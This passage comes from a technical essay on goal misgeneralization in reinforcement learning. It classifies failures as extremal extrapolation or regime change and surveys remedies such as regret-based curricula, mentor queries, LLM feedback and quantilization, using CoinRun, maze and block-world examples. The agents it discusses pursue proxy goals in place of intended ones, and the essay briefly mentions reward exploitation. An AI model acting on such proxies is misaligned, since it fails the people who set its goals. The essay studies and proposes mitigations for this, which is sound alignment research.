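The most serious objection to the distinction is that a goal away from the wall is also outside the training support, so moving the goal there is just another case of going beyond the data. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot on demonstrations of pushing an object to goals on one side of a table, tested it with goals on the other side, and called this an out-of-support problem.

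They also show how a change of coordinates can turn such a problem into an out-of-combination problem. The method describes each new input as a training input, called an anchor, plus a difference. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, then 45 is out of range. But 45 is also 30 plus 15, where 30 is a training input and 15 is a difference that occurs between training inputs, so only the combination is new. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) uses the same conversion in reinforcement learning from recorded data.

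In the block world, changing the coordinates can swap the two failure labels. The training boards in the earlier example have every width from 5 to 15, and the goal is always at the right wall.

| Way of describing a board | Goal moved: width 12, goal in column 7 | Board enlarged: width 20, goal in column 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Width and goal column | New combination of familiar values | Both values out of range |
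| Gap between goal and wall | Gap of 5, out of range | Gap of 0, familiar |
| Training board plus a familiar difference | Impossible | New combination, such as 12 plus 8 |

Measures of distribution shift have the same weakness. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish diversity shift, in which some features occur only in training or only in the test, from correlation shift, in which shared features have a new relation to the right answer. The distinction is still in use, for instance in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), and it looks like a good match for the two block-world failures. For features with separate values $z$ and right answers $y$, the two measures are

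$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\, q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|,$$

where $p$ describes training and $q$ the test. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both.

On a board ten columns wide, the block is equally likely to be in any column. The goal is in column 10 in training and equally likely to be in any column in the test. The policy must decide whether to push right.

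If the feature is whether there is room to the right of the block, both of its values occur in training and in the test. There is room 90% of the time. When there is room, pushing right is always correct in training but correct only half the time in the test. The correlation shift is 0.45 and the diversity shift is 0.

If the feature is the gap between the goal and the wall, it is always 0 in training and nonzero in 90% of test cases, so the diversity shift is 0.45 and the correlation shift is 0. Both measures assume that "push right" is correct equally often in training and in the test, which isn't true here. Reweighting the test cases to correct for this changes the numbers, but the first feature still has mostly correlation shift and the second mostly diversity shift.

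The problem also arises with real data. Cai and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to classify satellite images. After ordinary training, their method attributed most of the drop in accuracy on later images to unfamiliar features. After training with DANN, which makes the network learn features that look alike in earlier and later images, the method attributed most of the drop to a changed relation between features and labels. The images were the same in both cases, and DANN was no more accurate on the later ones.

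The objection is therefore right that two distributions alone do not determine the kind of shift. But the choice of coordinates is constrained, because a recoding works only if it matches the structure of the task. A method that recoded the inputs reduced the robot's average pushing error from 0.258 to 0.02, close to the 0.012 of the demonstrations. An ordinary network with the same recoded inputs still had an error of 0.159, so much of the improvement came from the method's added assumption about how anchors and differences combine. That assumption suited functions with repeating patterns but failed on polynomials.

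Even then, the method works only up to about the width of the training range beyond the data. With inputs from 20 to 40, the largest difference is 20, so the furthest point it can describe is 60. If a quantity never varied in training, the method can't go beyond its training value at all. This is why one entry in the table is "Impossible". The training boards all lie on the line where the goal's column equals the board's width, and adding differences between them only gives other boards on that line. The enlarged board is further along the line, but the board with the moved goal is off it, so the method can't reach it.

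This suggests an answer to the objection. In extremal extrapolation, a quantity moves further in a direction in which it already varied during training. In distributional regime change, something that training held constant starts to vary. Stretching or tilting the axes changes a board's coordinates but can't move the board onto or off the line through the training boards. The answer is incomplete, because a curved change of coordinates could make that line continue anywhere beyond the training boards. The argument also covers only boards described by two numbers, and nobody has tested it on networks that see thousands of pixels.

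By this standard, moving a goal can cause either failure. The robot's training goals varied from side to side, and the test goals continued in the same direction, so its failure was extremal extrapolation. If every training goal had been at one spot, the same test would have been a regime change. The two failures are especially hard to distinguish when an agent trains on a single board with a single starting position, because training has no variation for the test to extend.

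Another definition, the proxy-distinguishing shift of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, needs no coordinates. It separates the tests cleanly, but someone has to name the proxy first. If the proxy is reaching the right wall, the board with the moved goal distinguishes it from the true goal and the enlarged board does not. If the proxy is moving the block towards the goal by up to ten squares, the enlarged board distinguishes it instead.

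### Ordered quantities that cross a boundary

The hardest cases to classify are those where the test takes a quantity beyond its training range and this also changes the right behaviour. In Keys and Chests, the ratio of keys to chests rose above its training range, and keys came to outnumber chests. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the result as confusion about an instrumental goal, since keys are useful only for opening chests. The number of useless keys grows with the ratio, as one would expect in extremal extrapolation, but no key is useless until keys outnumber chests.

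A fair comparison needs two tests that are equally far from training, only one of which crosses the boundary. The ratio of keys to chests rose by a factor of four, from 0.5 in training to 2 in the test. Lowering the training ratio by the same factor gives one key for every eight chests, where collecting every key is still right. If an agent did well at that ratio but badly with two keys per chest, it would have failed because the test crossed the boundary, not because it was far from training.

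The language model that asked an unnecessary question when an expression had no unknowns needs a similar test. Its examples had two unknowns, and it did well with one and three. Zero is further from two than either of those, so distance could still explain the failure. Four is as far from two as zero is, but with four unknowns it would still be right to ask for a value first. If the model handled four correctly, distance could not explain its failure at zero.

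A maze can't have fewer than zero loops, so when the training mazes have none, no test can go equally far in the other direction. The evidence still points to regime change. A single loop is enough to make dead-end filling fail, because it breaks the rule that there is only one route between two points, and further loops don't break any new rule. But once the training mazes include a few loops, testing on mazes with many more is ordinary extrapolation. The networks that Knutson and colleagues retrained got worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes, in loops as well as in size. So the same variable can cause either failure, depending on whether it varied in training.

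Why DT-Net does poorly from new starts remains unclear. The start had one open neighbour in every training maze, so the test changed something that had been constant. But accuracy also fell steadily as the number of neighbours rose, as one would expect of a quantity moving further outside its training range. Training on mazes whose starts have one or two open neighbours, then testing on starts with three or four, would help to tell these explanations apart. If the network did well, the problem was that the number had never varied in training, and if accuracy still fell with each extra neighbour, the problem was that the number was higher than any seen in training.

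## Which remedies work for which failure

When a policy relies on a fixed arrangement, the most direct remedy is to vary that arrangement in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents run past the coin far less often in the test, and raising that percentage helped further.

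The designer has to know what to vary, because the agent did not learn to look for the coin from the other differences between CoinRun's levels.

The same remedy worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and enlarged that region from one training run to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes with cheese anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Varying the cheese's position slightly in every training maze therefore helped less than placing the coin at random in one CoinRun level out of fifty.

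The block world suggests why. Suppose the goal is in column 8, 9 or 10 in every training episode. A policy that first pushes the block to column 8, and then to the goal if the goal is further right, gets a perfect score of 0. When the goal can be in any of the ten columns, the same policy misses by an average of 2.8 squares. If 2% of training episodes place the goal at random across the whole board, any policy that fails for some columns sometimes loses reward during training. For the wall strategy, this penalty averages only 0.09 squares per episode, but a policy can't remove it by doing better when the goal is near the wall.

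The range of positions can't be the whole explanation. In a similar maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze in a small share of the levels, and ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels to succeed. When they restricted the cheese in those levels to an area near the corner, ordinary training failed however large they made the area. CoinRun may be easier because an agent running right passes close to most coins and only has to adjust its path a little. In a maze, the cheese may be down a different branch, which requires a different route from the start. Nobody has tested this explanation.

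### Choosing training levels by regret

If revealing levels are rare, a program can search for them and make the agent practise on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected return. On the ten-wide training board, pushing to the wall has a regret of 0. With the goal in column 1, that regret rises to 9, the highest on any board of that width. A board this rare hardly affects an average over training episodes, but a search for the highest regret would select it no matter how rare it was.

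The ideal result of such training is a policy whose regret is as low as possible on the worst mixture of levels, $\Lambda$:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any later mixture of the same levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mixture, and no more than that on any other. The proof doesn't depend on the share of revealing levels in the original training distribution.

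Searching for low scores instead of high regret would not work, because it would favor impossible levels. An impossible maze has a low score but no regret, since no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried searching for low scores, about 80% of the selected mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents hardly learned anything, even about ordinary levels.

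The program keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret. It alternates between training the agent on these and sampling new levels, which it stores if their estimated regret is high enough. A more advanced version also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the maze where ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have cheese away from the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, which edited levels and used a maze solver to calculate exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

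In a second maze, where a dish marked the cheese's usual place, 200 million steps of training with most regret-based methods prevented the failure better than 1,500 million steps of ordinary training. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per step of learning, with a run taking 80 minutes instead of 40.

The hard part is estimating regret without a solver. The usual substitute for the best possible return is the highest return the agent has had on that level. If the goal is in column 2 and the agent has pushed the block to the wall every time, its best and latest returns are both −8. Its estimated regret is therefore 0, and the program discards the board that would have corrected the agent. Only an episode in which the block happened to end near the goal would reveal the problem.

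Something like this seems to have happened in Keys and Chests, where the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, a high return is unlikely by chance.

Researchers are still working on better estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current approximations fail to identify the hardest levels, such as mazes where the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door on the only path. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses learnability, which favours levels the agent solves sometimes but not reliably, and which doesn't require knowing the best possible return. However, an agent that always pushes to the wall never solves the board with the goal in column 2, so learnability would rate that board no higher than an impossible one.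 Learnability might work better in CoinRun, where agents that ignore the coin still hit it fairly often.

Regret-based training doesn't require the designer to know which proxy the agent will learn, but it needs a simulator that can produce levels that expose the proxy, and a reward that is correct on those levels. When every training level had the cheese in the corner, the method succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese, so someone must first make the cheese's position adjustable.

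The method could also address extremal extrapolation, within the same limits. If the program can make boards 20 squares wide, a policy that stops after ten squares has a regret of up to 9 on them, and the search should find that regret. But if 20 is the maximum width, a policy that stops after 19 squares has no regret on any board the program can make, and it will fail on a board 40 squares wide.

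### Keeping more than one reward hypothesis

When training leaves the goal ambiguous, another approach is to resolve the ambiguity later. Armstrong and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

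The researchers then tried two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person chose the right candidate by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each, a choice that takes a single bit of information. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
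|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The agent with ordinary training scored 3.6 percentage points higher than the random agent, and the agent with human feedback scored 16.2 points higher than the random agent. The agent with human feedback still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the scores alone don't show whether it died on the way or didn't look for the coin.

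Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can often satisfy both candidate rewards in one episode, but it would be less useful in the block world. Suppose the goal is in column 6 and the candidates are "minus the distance to the goal" and "minus the distance to the right wall". A block in column 6 scores 0 and −4, a block in column 8 scores −2 and −2, and a block in column 10 scores −4 and 0. The average is −2 in every case, so the prudent agent has no reason to prefer the goal, and someone has to choose between the two candidates.

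The designer doesn't have to predict the change, but does need examples from the changed environment before relying on the agent. The true reward also has to be among the candidate rewards. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to judge how often it would be in more complex games. Choosing between rewards would not help an agent that heads for the right goal but stops too soon, because it already has the right reward.

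### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent asked a mentor for an action when its own action probabilities were unusually spread out compared with training, a sign of uncertainty. The mentor was a second agent that had been trained with randomly placed coins.

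Help improved the results, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the far right wall, when it had already passed the coin and the level had not ended. It seldom asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training observations look like and flags unusual ones. It did barely better than the first method when run on the raw images, and better still when run on the agent's internal representation of them. But neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random moments, probably because random requests often come early enough for the mentor to steer towards the coin.

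To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. The controller given the raw images called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the first agent's internal representation called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to do so near ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the first agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin.

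Detecting unfamiliarity is difficult here because the agent saw coins, ledges and monsters throughout training, and only their arrangement is new. A detector that uses the whole image has to detect a few displaced pixels, and one that uses the agent's own representation can't detect a change in a feature the agent has learned to ignore. If an agent in the block world ignores the goal, moving the goal would not change its confidence in pushing right.

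Extremal extrapolation should be easier to detect, since a larger board produces distances that never occurred in training. But the agent may stop being uncertain while it is still choosing the wrong action. For the agent whose preference for pushing over waiting is $10 - k$ after $k$ pushes, suppose that number is the log-odds of pushing, and that the agent asks for help whenever its likelier action has a probability below 90%. On the 20-wide board, with the block starting in column 1 and the goal in column 20, it asks after 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 pushes, and the mentor pushes each time. After 13 pushes, it gives waiting a probability of 95% and no longer asks. The block stops in column 14, six squares short of the goal, instead of the nine squares short it would stop without help.

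A mentor has to be available and know the right action, and each request takes the mentor's time. But the designer doesn't need to know in advance what will change.

### Feedback and intent from language models

Researchers can also use a language model to suggest what might change. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, reused the maze with cheese in a region at the top right. They paused training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the training mazes didn't separate the cheese from its location. It also listed larger mazes as a risk, but the researchers did not pursue this.

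They next ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and asked GPT-4 which route was better in each of 1,800 pairs. The order of the routes affected its answers, so they asked about each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then continued training the agent in the original mazes with this model in place of the original reward.

When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the method outperformed ordinary training for seven of the ten region sizes and matched it for the other three. The largest gain was at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training, because in those mazes even a perfect reward model gives the highest reward to the same routes as a reward for reaching the corner.

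The language model didn't have to be good at solving mazes. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. Such feedback reduces how much the designer has to foresee, though someone still has to build the suggested mazes. If the true reward is available in those mazes, training on them directly would be simpler.

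Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to infer what a person intended. Their robots learn a reward from demonstrations, such as putting a paintbrush in a bag. The language model compares these with movements the person did not prefer and describes the difference in general terms, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets unfamiliar objects, the language model matches each one to a training object with the same role or marks it as irrelevant. Modelling clay counts as a paintbrush, but a toothbrush does not. The robot then applies its old reward to the translated scene:

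$$\tilde{R}(\xi') = R\big(f(\xi')\big),$$

where $\xi'$ is a possible sequence of movements in the new scene and $f$ is the translation.

Amin and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer, using more than 50 unfamiliar objects. Inferring intent did 20% better than the next best method at packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better at two easier tasks. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by similar descriptions, or by prompting a language model without giving it the intent.

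If every demonstration involves a paintbrush, the demonstrations can't distinguish "paintbrushes" from "art supplies", so the method relies on the language model's general knowledge of what people usually want. The method therefore suits cases where the relevant object changes, but an unusual intention could mislead it. Amin and colleagues report that the inferred intent can be too broad or too narrow, and that the system doesn't abstain when it is uncertain. The method also needs a written description of each object.

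The translation changes only what the objects are and leaves quantities such as the robot's position unchanged, so it does not help when a distance is beyond the training range.

### Reading the policy before using it

A person who can read a policy may find its fault without running a test. Reading Marton's decision tree for the lava world, for example, shows that it followed the wall instead of looking for the goal. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), the researchers used what they had read in the tree to decide what to vary. They retrained the policy with the goal and lava in random places, and the new tree solved the randomised levels. It was still readable and now included steps for recognising the goal and walking into it.

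Reading the decision tree would also work for extremal failure, because a rule such as "after ten pushes, wait" is as easy to see there as a rule about walls. The designer doesn't have to know beforehand what will change, but the reader has to recognise that a rule depends on something that could change.

The drawbacks are in the trees' performance and size. Trees trained by this method matched neural networks at balancing a pole, where both scored 500, but averaged −57 in a lunar-landing game where a neural network averaged 241. Converting a trained network into a tree often lost much of the network's performance, and in those cases someone reading the tree is studying a different policy from the one that did well in training.

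A tree also has to be small enough for a person to follow. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify tree policies by trying an edit, rerunning the policy, and keeping the edit only if the policy does about as well as before. This could cause trouble if the runs use only training conditions. Suppose a tree contains the rule "if the goal is to the left, push left", but the goal is always at the right wall in training. Removing that rule wouldn't hurt performance in those runs, so pruning might delete the one part of the policy that would have handled a moved goal.

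### Limiting optimisation

Garrabrant recommended two remedies for extremal Goodhart, regularisation and quantilization. Regularisation includes penalties like the KL penalty described earlier. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $P$ over actions, such as what a careful person might do. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$ and chooses among those at random. If no actions tie at the cutoff, the probability of choosing action $x$ is

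$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the exact version, which also handles ties. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten apple. If the heap has 1,000 apples and $q$ is 0.1, the chance of picking the rotten one is at most 1 in 100, even if the ranking puts it first.

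The earlier example of model insufficiency shows the benefit. The true value was $G = s - s^2/40$ and the analyst used $M = s$. Suppose $s$ is equally likely under $P$ to be any whole number from 1 to 30.

| How the analyst chooses $s$ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| At random | 7.6 |
| At random from the top half | 9.3 |
| At random from the top tenth | 8.0 |
| The highest | 7.5 |

Moderate selection does best here, while choosing the highest value does slightly worse than choosing at random. But the right fraction to select depends on where the approximation stops being accurate, which the analyst doesn't know. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

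*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that this kind of restraint adds enough safety to justify the significant loss of performance it would probably cause. The restraint limits an agent's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is reliable. The paper is more positive about training that ignores consequences beyond a limited horizon, which can stop an agent from learning elaborate ways to exploit its reward.

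Limiting optimisation does little when the goal has simply moved, because the policy still ranks the wrong actions highest. Suppose a quantilizer ranks the ten columns by how far right they are, with all ten equally likely under $P$ and $q = 0.3$. It leaves the block in column 8, 9 or 10 with equal probability, whereas a full optimiser always chooses column 10. In training, where the goal is in column 10, the quantilizer misses by 1 square on average and the optimiser by 0. When the goal moves to column 2, they miss by 7 and 8. Removing the ranking altogether would reduce the average miss to 3.7 with the goal in column 2, but the agent would then miss by 4.5 in training because it would no longer be attempting the task.

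Like the KL penalty, quantilization doesn't help on the larger board either, because that agent stops too early instead of going too far.

### Larger boards and longer computation

Training on larger boards addresses extremal extrapolation, as varying the goal's position addresses regime change. Larger boards should remove a ten-square limit, but if the goal is always at the right wall, the agent has no reason to look for it, even on boards a thousand columns wide. Placing the goal randomly on ten-wide boards teaches the agent to look for it but leaves the limit in place. A designer who expects both changes has to vary both board size and goal position, and should still test size separately, because Knutson and colleagues' maze networks got worse at larger mazes after training on more varied mazes.

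Training on the largest size may take too much compute. The alternative is a network that can repeat the same step more times on a larger input, like the recurrent maze solvers that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained. Using such a network can take a lot of computation. One needed 3,000 iterations for the largest mazes. The designer also has to know in advance that size will change and that repeating a step is the right way to handle it.

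Extra computation helps only if the network has learned a sound procedure and needs more time to finish it. It didn't help the maze solver handle loops, and it wouldn't help an agent that counts its pushes, because that agent already has enough time to decide at each step and stops because of the count.

Changing the policy's inputs would work better there. If the policy receives only the difference between the goal's column and the block's, and has no memory, it can't count pushes or tell where the wall is. The rule "push right while the difference is positive, left while it is negative" then passes both tests. But the designer would have to know beforehand that the wall's position and the number of pushes don't matter, and the same policy would fail on a board with an obstacle between the block and the goal.
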